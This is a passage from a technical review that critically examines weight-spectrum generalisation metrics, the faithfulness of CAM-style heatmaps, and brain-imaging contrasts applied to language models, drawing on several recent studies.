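where $r$ sets how strongly the calculation favours small weights. If $r$ takes the value that minimises $F$, which is 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue, the formula reduces to

$$F=\frac{1+\ln 2\pi}{2}+\frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda_i}.$$

The eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 have an arithmetic mean of 3.75 and a geometric mean of 2.83, so the ratio of the two means is 1.33. The lowest possible ratio is 1, which occurs when all the eigenvalues are equal.

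Wilson and colleagues computed the score for many image classifiers from a public library and found a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy, stronger than for the older alpha-based measures. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. Neither language-model result is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 when there are only six models. The models in each family also differ in size, and larger ones generally do better, so a fair test would measure whether the score improves on predictions made from parameter count alone. Wilson and colleagues also note that the derivation assumes a model fits its training data exactly, which large language models often don't. The score showed no correlation with accuracy for vision transformers, or for models trained with dropout (randomly switching off units)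 just before the final layer.

They also followed single networks through training and report correlations above 0.9 between the score and the test error. They had to fix $r$ for the whole run, and they set it to 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue at the point where test error was lowest. For a spectrum of a given shape, $F$ is lowest exactly when the mean eigenvalue equals $1/r$, so this choice largely guarantees that the score will be lowest where the test error is. When they recalculated $r$ at each step for the vision models, the correlation was poor. They acknowledge as a limitation that $r$ has to be tuned afterwards for these models. The comparisons between finished models don't have this problem, since each model's own weights determine $r$.

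To connect the score with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues use a family of eigenvalue distributions from *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025). Its two main parameters are κ and β, and they call the ratio κ/β the heaviness. They prove that for a fixed κ the score has a single best heaviness, and that once a network reaches it, a larger κ improves the score further. This supports heavy tails less than their title suggests. In the simplest case of their model, κ/β is proportional to the mean eigenvalue, so the best heaviness is a best scale. Raising κ while the mean stays fixed can lower $F$ only by bringing the geometric mean closer to the arithmetic mean, which makes the eigenvalues more even.

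### Changing the statistic without changing the network

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses the harmless-change test to argue against these measures. It begins with a rescaling like the one that multiplied unit A's activation by ten, but applied to a whole layer. Multiplying all the weights of one ReLU layer by $b$ and dividing those of the next by $b$ leaves every output unchanged.

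With $b=10$, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the first layer become 100, 200, 400 and 800. Their sum, which is the squared Frobenius norm, rises from 15 to 1,500, and the largest eigenvalue rises from 8 to 800. A suitable $b$ can give the layer any positive norm. Alpha stays at 1.96 because its formula uses only the ratios $\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min}$, which are still 1, 2, 4 and 8. But weighted alpha, which multiplies alpha by the base-10 logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, rises from 1.8 to 5.7.

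Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over both layers, as Martin, Peng and Mahoney did, gives the same conclusion. This is true of the plain norms but not of their logarithms. The logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rises by ln 100 in one layer and falls by ln 100 in the other, so their average does not change. The average weighted alpha does change, unless the two layers have the same alpha.

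Norms can also be unreliable without deliberate rescaling. *Position* (2025) finds that mild changes to the training procedure alter the predictions of several norms even when the network's accuracy is stable.

Alpha stays the same under rescaling only if the whole layer changes by the same factor. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, each reading one input with a weight of 1, and a final layer passes each unit to its own output, also with a weight of 1. All the eigenvalues are 1. Rescaling only the first unit by ten, as with unit A, changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 1 in the first layer and to 0.01 and 1 in the final one. This changes the ratios between eigenvalues, and in a large layer such changes can make almost any spectrum heavy-tailed. Wilson and colleagues' score also changes, since the ratio of the two means in the final layer goes from 1 to about 5.

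Mason-Williams and colleagues test alpha differently, by replacing the weights of whole layers. Re-initialising a layer restores its exact weights from before training, while re-randomising it draws new random weights from the same distribution. Earlier work had shown that networks have robust layers, which can undergo one or both operations with little loss of accuracy, and critical layers, which cannot.

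They trained 100 six-layer networks on MNIST, to an average accuracy of 96.8%. Each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the good range. Re-initialising the first layer lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, but re-initialising the third, fourth or fifth lowered it by less than 2, and the altered networks gave the same answer as the originals on 96% to 97% of test images. The alphas of these re-initialised layers varied widely and were often far above 6. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance, even when the new layer had an alpha of around 5.

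They then re-randomised one layer at a time in larger published models, ten times per layer. For Pythia-1B, whose initial weights are public, they could also reset layers to those weights.

| Network | Accuracy before | Average alpha before | Rank correlation of alpha and accuracy after replacing layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MNIST networks | 96.8% | 3.8 to 4.8, by layer | −0.05 |
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 3.4 | 0.01 |
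| ViT (a vision transformer) | 79.1% | 4.3 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 3.9 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 4.0 | −0.13 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 4.8 | −0.67 to 0.39, by layer type |

Alpha missed some harmful changes and flagged others that did much less harm. In ResNet34, 43% of the re-randomised downsampling layers had an alpha in the good range, but accuracy fell to 16% on average. In ViT, accuracy was still 78% after re-randomising the weights that compute an attention layer's queries and keys, although fewer than 2% of the new alphas were in the good range. In Pythia-1B, re-initialising the corresponding weights lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 42.2% and raised alpha to 29 on average. Transformers can tolerate such damage because the residual stream carries information past the damaged layer.

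The near-zero correlations are not very surprising, because re-initialised and re-randomised weights come from the same distribution and so have similar eigenvalues. The only relevant difference is that the rest of the network learned to work with the original random numbers and not with the new ones, which no statistic of a single layer's weights could detect. *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, reports correlations between −0.21 and 0.13 for the individual MNIST layers, roughly what one would expect if alpha carried no information about the difference. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a measure that works much better, with a correlation of −0.78, but it requires data, because it counts how often corresponding units in the old and new layers differ in whether they are active on the test images.

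Alpha is unreliable even as a measure of how much a layer has learned, rather than how much the network needs it. A defender of alpha could also say that a value of 29 is correct in this sense, because the layer is untrained and the network performs well in spite of it. But when Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 random layers of 512 by 512 weights, about one in six had an alpha between 2 and 6. The share was 6% for a typical layer of ResNet34 and 8% for one of ViT.

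The power law itself is also in doubt. For the MNIST networks, other heavy-tailed curves fitted the eigenvalues significantly better. For the larger models, most comparisons were inconclusive, and a pure power law never beat the log-normal distribution. (One of the rival curves was a power law with an exponential cutoff, which the theory behind alpha allows.)

### Training with a fixed alpha

Replacing a layer after training doesn't show whether training has to produce a good alpha. To test this, Mason-Williams and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, fixed $\Sigma$, and trained only $U$ and $V$. The matrix $V^{\top}$ picks out directions in the input, $\Sigma$ stretches each of them, and $U$ sends the results to directions in the output. The stretching factors are the square roots of the eigenvalues, so fixing them fixes alpha.

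Mason-Williams and colleagues held alpha at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 in MNIST networks, with ten networks per range. Those at 18 to 20 averaged 90.2% accuracy, and accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the three ranges. All of them fell short of the 96.8% reached with ordinary training, a shortfall the researchers attribute to the constraint on $\Sigma$.

In a further experiment, they set all the stretching factors to 1 at the start and then trained different parts of the network.

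| Parts trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\Sigma$ only | 37.2% |
| $U$ only | 93.2% |
| $V$ only | 94.9% |
| $U$ and $V$ | 95.5% |
| $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ | 97.5% |

Training all three parts gave an average alpha of 34, so a network can generalise well with an alpha far outside the good range. Training only the stretching factors brought alpha down to 10, much nearer that range, but gave by far the worst network. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that the spectrum plays a minor part in learning. This slightly understates its role, because training it along with the other two parts cut the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%.

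They also suggest why trained networks so often have an alpha between 2 and 6. Alpha after training depends on alpha before it, and the usual ways of choosing initial weights, together with the usual training algorithm, tend to produce values in that range. When they started networks with an unusually high alpha, training lowered it and the networks generalised, though in some it stayed above 6. Networks that started with an alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn. The spectrum therefore has some relevance, since a very heavy tail at the start can evidently do harm.

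### Can both results be right?

Wilson and colleagues describe their score as "strongly predictive of model quality", while Mason-Williams and colleagues advise against using such metrics because their relation to performance is spurious. Most of the evidence on both sides is compatible, because Wilson and colleagues compared models that came out of ordinary training and Mason-Williams and colleagues built networks that ordinary training would hardly ever produce. A score can predict quality among ordinarily trained models even if changing the score does not change the quality.

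The two papers also test different quantities. Wilson and colleagues' score uses the final layer and is not alpha, and Mason-Williams and colleagues do not test it. Their layer replacements would not have tested it well either, because re-randomising the final layer reduced both vision models, ResNet34 and ViT, to about 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. In both papers, the statistics tried on vision transformers did not track accuracy.

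The studies do conflict over why the correlation exists. At least on MNIST, fixing alpha at 18 to 20 did no more harm than fixing it at 2 to 6, which is evidence against heavy tails being part of what makes a network generalise. But the conclusion that these metrics "cannot predict or explain" generalisation is too strong about prediction. Loftus's detector predicts accuracy very well when only label noise varies, and the weights of Prakash and Martin's digit network showed a warning sign that its training accuracy did not. Alpha is a reasonable way to spot odd behaviour in one of many similar networks, but a poor criterion for choosing between unrelated models. It is also a dangerous training target, because training can reach it without improving the network.

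### A rating says little about the mechanism

Even a perfect quality score would not show what a network computes. Alpha depends only on $\Sigma$. Replacing $U$ and $V$ with random rotations leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, but the layer then responds to different inputs and produces different outputs. In the experiment with $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, most of what the network learned could go into $U$ and $V$, which don't affect alpha.

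Other researchers read mechanisms from individual weights, which requires those directions. The toy network's eigenvalues, 4 and 0, would be the same if its units added the two numbers instead of subtracting them. In an image-recognition network, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) found a unit that responds to cars. Its incoming weights show that window detectors excite it when they fire in the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors when they fire in the lower part. An experimenter can test this account of how the network recognises a car by moving the wheels. The account depends on knowing that the earlier units detect windows and wheels, which the weights between the two layers do not reveal. Olah and colleagues learned that by studying which images activate those units.

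## Heatmaps that highlight image regions the network cannot see

In an image-recognition network, activations show both which images a unit responds to and where in each image it responds. Most such networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations with one value per position. A filter that detects fur, for example, gives high values wherever there is fur. Later layers turn the feature maps into a score for each class, such as "tiger cat". The most popular kind of heatmap combines the feature maps into one picture, which should show the parts of the image that raised the score.

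### From feature maps to a heatmap

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works for networks with a particularly simple ending. These networks average each feature map into one number and add up the averages, with one weight per map. If $A^f_p$ is the activation of map $f$ at position $p$, $P$ is the number of positions and $w^f$ is the weight that a class gives to map $f$, the score of that class is

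$$s=\sum_f w^f\,\frac1P\sum_p A^f_p=\frac1P\sum_p\sum_f w^f A^f_p.$$

The inner sum on the right, $\sum_f w^f A^f_p$, is the CAM heatmap. The score is the average of the heatmap, so CAM divides the score exactly among the positions.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks. They replaced the weight with a gradient, which measures how fast the score rises when one activation rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, so that each feature map gets a single coefficient:

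$$\alpha^f=\frac1P\sum_p\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_p},\qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_p=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_f\alpha^f A^f_p\Big).$$

Software then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image and colours it in.

Grad-CAM's averaging discards information about which positions affect the score. Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions, activations (3, 3) and gradients (1, 0), so that the score is 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives (1.5, 1.5), although changing the second activation has no effect on the score. A second network that averages the same two activations has gradients (0.5, 0.5) and also scores 3. Its Grad-CAM heatmap is also (1.5, 1.5), which is correct in this case, but a reader couldn't tell the two networks apart from their heatmaps.

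Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own gradient before combining the maps:

$$\text{HiResCAM}_p=\sum_f\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_p}A^f_p.$$

This gives (3, 0) for the first network and (1.5, 1.5) for the second. If only one fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the HiResCAM values are the terms the network sums to get the score, apart from a constant. With more layers, this is no longer guaranteed, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

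Draelos and Carin prove that all three methods give the same heatmap, after rescaling for display, on networks with the simple ending that CAM requires. Many modern networks, including standard ResNets, have this ending, so the averaging error does not affect them when the method uses their last feature maps.

### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested these methods on networks in which part of the image cannot influence the output, so any heat on that part is an error.

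They began with a theorem about an untrained network that has $V$ filters, a step that keeps the largest activation in each small block of the feature maps, and one final layer. The final layer ignores the lower half of every map, and all other weights are random with variance $\tau^2$. If the maps measure $h\times w$ before the block step and $h'\times w'$ after it, and $V$ is greater than 20, the expected heat at position $p$ is

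$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Grad-CAM}_p]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_p\rVert_2,$$

where $m_p$ is the patch of the image that the filters read at that position. Only the last factor depends on the position, and it measures how bright the patch is. The expected heat is therefore positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, even in the half that the network ignores.

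The theorem is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it sounds, because in a random network Grad-CAM's coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive, and its ReLU sets negative totals to zero, which by itself makes the average heat positive. Grad-CAM's behavior on trained networks matters more.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore trained a version of VGG16, a standard network design, on the ImageNet photographs. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers permanently set the weights leading out of the bottom nine rows to zero. Each position in these maps draws on a large patch of the image, so the top five rows still cover most of it. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network's first guess was right for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

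Each test image showed two animals of the same kind, one of them in the blind strip. A hundred of the images were collages of two photographs, and another hundred came from an image generator. Each score below is the heat in the strip as a percentage of the heat in the whole picture, with heat measured as the square root of the sum of the squared heatmap values.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Collages | Generated images |
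|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average positive gradient, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, with active positions counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Class score when the map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Drop in score when the map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Coefficients that maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
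| EigenCAM | Main direction of variation in the maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the heatmap's total squared intensity lies in the strip, not 22.7%. An even heatmap would score 49. Grad-CAM therefore favours the visible part, but it still highlights an animal that has no effect on the output. This happens because a filter for fur responds to both animals. The upper animal's fur raises the class score, so the fur map gets a positive coefficient, which applies to the lower animal as well.

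ScoreCAM and AblationCAM also highlight regions the network cannot see, even though they intervene on the network or its input. AblationCAM, for instance, removes a whole feature map and measures the drop in the score. The drop shows that the map matters, but not where in the image it matters.

HiResCAM does not highlight regions the network cannot see, but it leaves the bottom 61% of the image blank, including a band covering 37% of the image that the network can see through the overlapping patches. A heatmap can therefore be exact for the last feature maps and still be wrong about which pixels the network can see.

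### Comparing heatmaps with those of random networks

The best-known earlier test of heatmaps used random networks as null models, a method researchers later applied to probes and sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. In a second test, they compared the heatmaps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a heatmap looks the same for both networks, it cannot be explaining what the network learned from the real labels.

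According to Draelos and Carin, three methods kept producing convincing pictures and so failed:

- Guided Backpropagation traces the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values on the way. Other researchers had shown that this partly reconstructs the input image.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM heatmap.
- Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel by its own gradient, so the original image can show through.

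Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed.

Later researchers questioned the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures may come from the chosen tasks. If a task makes almost any network depend on the same pixels, a faithful method will give similar heatmaps for different networks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that uninformative, noise-like heatmaps easily score high. They also showed that strongly active feature maps tend to keep a strong influence on the output after the layers above them are randomized, so even a good heatmap should change only partly.

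A heatmap has to depend on what the network has learned, so it must pass some version of the randomisation test, but the two-position network shows that passing is not enough. If random weights change the network's gradients from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the Grad-CAM heatmap goes from (1.5, 1.5) to blank, which counts as a pass. If the gradients change to (0, 1) instead, the network relies entirely on the other position, but the heatmap stays at (1.5, 1.5). Grad-CAM uses only the average gradient across positions, so it can pass the randomisation tests and still highlight the blind strip.

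### Brain scans with a known source of signal

The blind strip shows where heat should be absent, but checking whether heat appears in the right places requires knowing what a trained network relies on. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) addressed this using about 45,000 unaltered brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They designed quantities for the networks to predict, each tied to a single brain region.

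Brain regions vary together, so a network trained to predict a raw measurement such as the volume of the hippocampus might estimate it from the ventricles, fluid-filled cavities that are much easier to see. A heatmap that highlighted the ventricles would then be correct. To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues identified the main patterns of variation shared by other brain measurements, predicted the raw volume from those patterns, and kept only the part of it that the prediction missed. They checked this method by blanking out the region in question and training new networks. For the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the share of variation that the network could predict fell from 74% to zero. The check was less successful for the brain stem, where the share fell only from 77% to 31%.

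The table gives the share of scans with a hit, meaning that the correct region was among the three most highlighted. SmoothGrad, in the last column, averages the gradient at each point over 20 slightly noisy copies of the scan.

| Predicted quantity | Grad-CAM, last layer | Grad-CAM, earlier layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 71% | 90% | 99% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 0% | 99% |
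| Caudate, volume | 84% | 8% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 65% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 4% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 18% | 99% |

Siegel and colleagues write that Grad-CAM "consistently failed", which is a little harsh, since the last layer found four of the eight regions in more than 60% of scans. But someone with a real medical question cannot know whether their question resembles the caudate or the putamen. Siegel and colleagues blame the coarse grid and the assumption that the last layers assemble simple features into whole objects, which suits objects such as cats better than slight changes in brain tissue. Gradient averaging is probably not the main cause, because the networks were ResNets.

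Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer, strongly highlighted places well outside the correct region. For the thickness of the short insular gyrus, four versions of LRP did so in 86% to 99% of scans, compared with 4% for SmoothGrad.

This second result is weaker evidence than the first. To predict the part of a region's volume that the rest of the brain doesn't explain, a network has to take the rest of the brain into account. Blanking out the region makes prediction impossible, but this doesn't prove that the network ignores everything else, so some of LRP's "false" heat could be faithful. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, but reply that medical heatmaps should prioritize regions directly related to the prediction. Doctors could reasonably want that, but it is a standard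 of usefulness more than of faithfulness. Grad-CAM's misses are still unfaithful, because the network must have used the correct region.

The choice of heatmap method can reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans and applied it to 142 patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease that often enlarges the ventricles. The ventricles contributed strongly to the patients' high estimated ages according to LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad and two other methods indicated that the ventricles contributed less than in healthy people, which would sound just as plausible in a paper.

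Such conflicts are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to unstated assumptions, such as what counts as the absence of a feature, and want researchers to report these assumptions along with the heatmap.

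On 7,769 ImageNet photographs, the ranking was nearly the reverse. Grad-CAM and LRP put much of their heat inside the outline of the labelled object, while SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues conclude that designers have tuned Grad-CAM and LRP to natural images. But the comparison is uneven, because they checked what the brain networks needed but assumed that the ImageNet network relied on the whole object and nothing else. If a network recognises a boat partly from the water, a faithful heatmap should highlight some of the water and get a low score for it.

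### Larger vision models

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026), Cedro and Chlebus tested whether more capable networks have clearer heatmaps. They applied five heatmap methods to 11 models with between 7 million and 303 million parameters. The images were photographs of pets and chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 or a collapsed lung, with outlines marking the animal or the diseased area. For an outline containing 1,000 pixels, for example, they measured what share of the 1,000 most highlighted pixels lay inside it.

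A random heatmap would score about 0.30 on the pets, because the animals fill 30% of the average picture. Grad-CAM scored 0.37 for ResNet-18, 0.41 for the larger ResNet-101 and 0.32 for the largest model, a vision transformer that classified the pets almost perfectly. The best score, 0.46, came from a medium-sized ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. For collapsed lungs, every combination of model and method scored between 0.01 and 0.03, close to the chance level of 0.014. Pretraining made the heatmaps depend more on learned weights but did not consistently improve their scores.

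A low score could come from a bad heatmap or from a good heatmap of a network that relies on something else. For example, Draelos and Carin mention a network that detected pneumonia from metal tokens on the X-rays, and a faithful heatmap of that network would score close to zero. The study therefore shows that scale does not reliably bring heatmaps closer to what experts expect to see, but not whether it makes them more faithful.

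### The case for heatmaps

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness when they introduced Grad-CAM. They covered one patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM was far quicker than covering every patch, but all four correlations are weak. Guided Grad-CAM, which scored highest, later failed the randomisation tests.

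Newer methods tend to keep the gradients separate for each position, as HiResCAM does. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, build on one of these, LayerCAM, and split the network into two parts whose weights are never negative. In their VGG16 benchmark, the hottest point of Grad-CAM++ fell on the object in 83% of cases, against 46% for a random heatmap. But when they deleted the most highlighted parts of the image first, the class score fell more slowly with Grad-CAM++ than with the random heatmap. This test may be partly unfair to Grad-CAM++, since deleting scattered random pieces can ruin a picture faster than removing one smooth patch. LayerCAM beat the random heatmap on both measures.

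Heatmaps have also exposed real faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source, but its accuracy on a separate test was 82%. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the pictured doctors were men while 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90%. The heatmap helped them find the problem, but the improvement is better evidence that the problem was gender.

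Nobody had planted that shortcut, but in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted one by linking the backgrounds of training images to their labels. Several heatmap methods revealed it. Even so, people who saw the heatmaps were poor at spotting defective networks and relied mainly on the networks' predictions. A 2022 follow-up found the methods ineffective when the person reading the explanation did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if the shortcut had no obvious location, such as background blur. Some heatmaps also indicated a shortcut in networks that did not use it.

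## Brain-imaging contrasts applied to language models

Several teams have borrowed the contrast, the standard procedure of functional MRI, to find the parts of a language model that handle grammar, arithmetic or other people's beliefs. A contrast compares activity during a task with activity during a control condition and marks where the two differ.

### How a contrast works, and the dead salmon

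Functional MRI tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes a few seconds after neurons become more active. The scanner records a signal from each small cube of the brain, called a voxel, while the participant alternates between blocks of the task ("on") and blocks of rest or a control task ("off"). For each voxel, the analyst fits the model

$$y_t=b+c\,x_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the signal at time $t$, $b$ is its baseline, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and $x_t$ is 1 during "on" blocks and 0 during "off" blocks, adjusted for the delay in blood flow. Dividing the estimate of $c$ by its standard error gives a t-statistic. The analyst colours in the voxel if chance alone would rarely produce a t-statistic that large.

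What an activation map shows depends on the control condition. Looking at faces engages the whole visual system, so researchers find face regions by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects. To find language regions, they compare sentences with lists of non-words. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, they compare stories about a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph, which also involve information that is no longer true but don't require reasoning about a mind.

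Analysts who test many voxels without correcting for their number can find brain activity where there is none. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this with a dead salmon. The researchers put the fish in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They used a threshold of p < 0.001, which one voxel in a thousand passes by chance. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass with no real activity. The salmon's map showed an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

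Two standard corrections each removed both clusters, even with their limits relaxed to 25%. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive in the whole map. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Every major software package offered such corrections, but Bennett and colleagues found that only 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* had used one.

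### A map of 259,744 values

*On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to Galactica-125M, a small language model from Meta. Each experiment alternated eleven "off" prompts on random topics with ten "on" prompts on one subject, such as palaeontology or pathology. The model generated up to ten tokens per prompt, and the researchers recorded 259,744 values from its layers for each token. They fitted the on/off model to each value separately.

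At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, about 13,000 of these values would pass by chance (259,744 × 0.05). Nencka and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Their overall threshold was 0.0001, so each value needed a p-value below about 4 in 10 billion. The probability of even one false positive is then at most 1 in 10,000, if the test's assumptions hold.

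The calculation's assumption that every token is a separate observation is doubtful, because the ten tokens that answer one prompt share its topic and wording. An experiment with 21 prompts therefore has fewer than 210 independent observations, so its p-values are too small. A control experiment with two sets of random-topic prompts suggests that this error did not create most of the map. Few values passed the significance threshold, and none passed consistently across repeated runs.

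Prompts on the five subjects activated different but overlapping sets of values, with the largest overlap between medical imaging and pathology. New prompts on the same subject activated much the same set. Nencka and colleagues could also identify the subject of a held-out run by checking which subject's set had the largest share of its values active.

Such a map can be statistically sound and still include many values that the model never uses. The correction makes it unlikely that a difference is due to chance, but it doesn't show what effect the difference has. For example, prompts about fossils contain different words from other prompts, so a value that tracks those words will pass the test even if no later layer uses it. Nencka and colleagues suggest that such maps could help people steer a model or choose which weights to fine-tune. That would require the active values to affect the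 output, which the experiment didn't test because it only recorded them.

### A "language network" in language models

Ablation can test whether the units selected by a brain-imaging contrast contribute to a model's performance on language tasks. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi and three co-authors compared how units in 18 language models responded to sentences and non-words. They selected the units that best distinguished the two and set them to zero. This harmed the models' performance on language tasks more than zeroing the same number of other units did. An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, compares the effect to a stroke that damages a person's language and leaves other abilities intact.

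*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) argues that a few outlier units could explain the result. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing these values less precisely can ruin a model. If the contrast selects such units because their values are large, zeroing them will damage the model's language ability along with its other abilities. Zero is also an unusual value for many units, so zeroing them can push the model into a state that no input produces.

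AlKhamissi's team ranked units by a t-statistic, which corrects for the size of a unit's values. This weakens the argument that their method favors outliers, meaning units with unusually large values. Suppose a unit averages 2 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying all its values by 20 raises both the difference and the standard deviation to 20, so the t-statistic stays the same. The method therefore selects an outlier only if that unit reliably distinguishes sentences from non-words. Some outliers may do so, and a random sample of units would contain few of them, so a fairer comparison would ablate other units with equally large values.

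The outlier explanation also predicts that removing a model's language units would damage its other abilities. In the EPFL article, AlKhamissi asks whether a model that handles images could still recognise objects or do mathematics after losing these units. If the model lost only language, it would be hard to attribute the loss to a few units on which all its abilities depend.

### Units for grammar

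Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the method to grammar. They tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between subject and verb in "the keys are", with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each phenomenon, one grammatical and one not. They used half of the pairs to locate units, then ablated those units and checked whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half. Splitting the data avoids the error of selecting voxels by some measure and then reporting the same measure, now inflated, for those voxels. Bennett and colleagues distinguish this error from multiple comparisons.

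The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing units.

| Share of units zeroed | Units located by the contrast | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The located units clearly matter more than random ones at the two smaller sizes. At 5%, random damage is nearly as harmful, so the result provides little evidence about grammar. The effect also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Zeroing 1% of the units lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and Mistral's by 12.72, but DeepSeek's by only 0.76.

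Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether the method keeps selecting the same outliers. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and used the method to select units in two separate halves of the data. The two sets shared 1.03% of their units, about what chance would produce. With the real labels, the overlap was between 63% and 95%, depending on the phenomenon. The method therefore does not select units just because they have large values. Some outliers could still respond to grammar and cause much of the damage when zeroed.

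A second version of the ablation set units to a mean value instead of zero. The loss was 7.88 points for located units and 5.82 for random ones, a much smaller gap than before. Mean ablation usually gives each unit its own average, but here every ablated unit received the same number, the average over all units in the model. In five of the seven models this number was nearly zero, so the test hardly differed from the original one. The extra damage from random units probably comes mostly from the other two models, GPT-2 and Gemma. A test with each unit's own average would be more informative.

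Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for one type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for other types, compared with 6% to 8% for grammatical phenomena that don't involve agreement. They conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. However, when they located units by swapping in different nouns or verbs while keeping the sentence grammatical, these units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. This is only slightly below the lowest overlap between types of agreement, so some of the shared units may respond to changes of wording in general.

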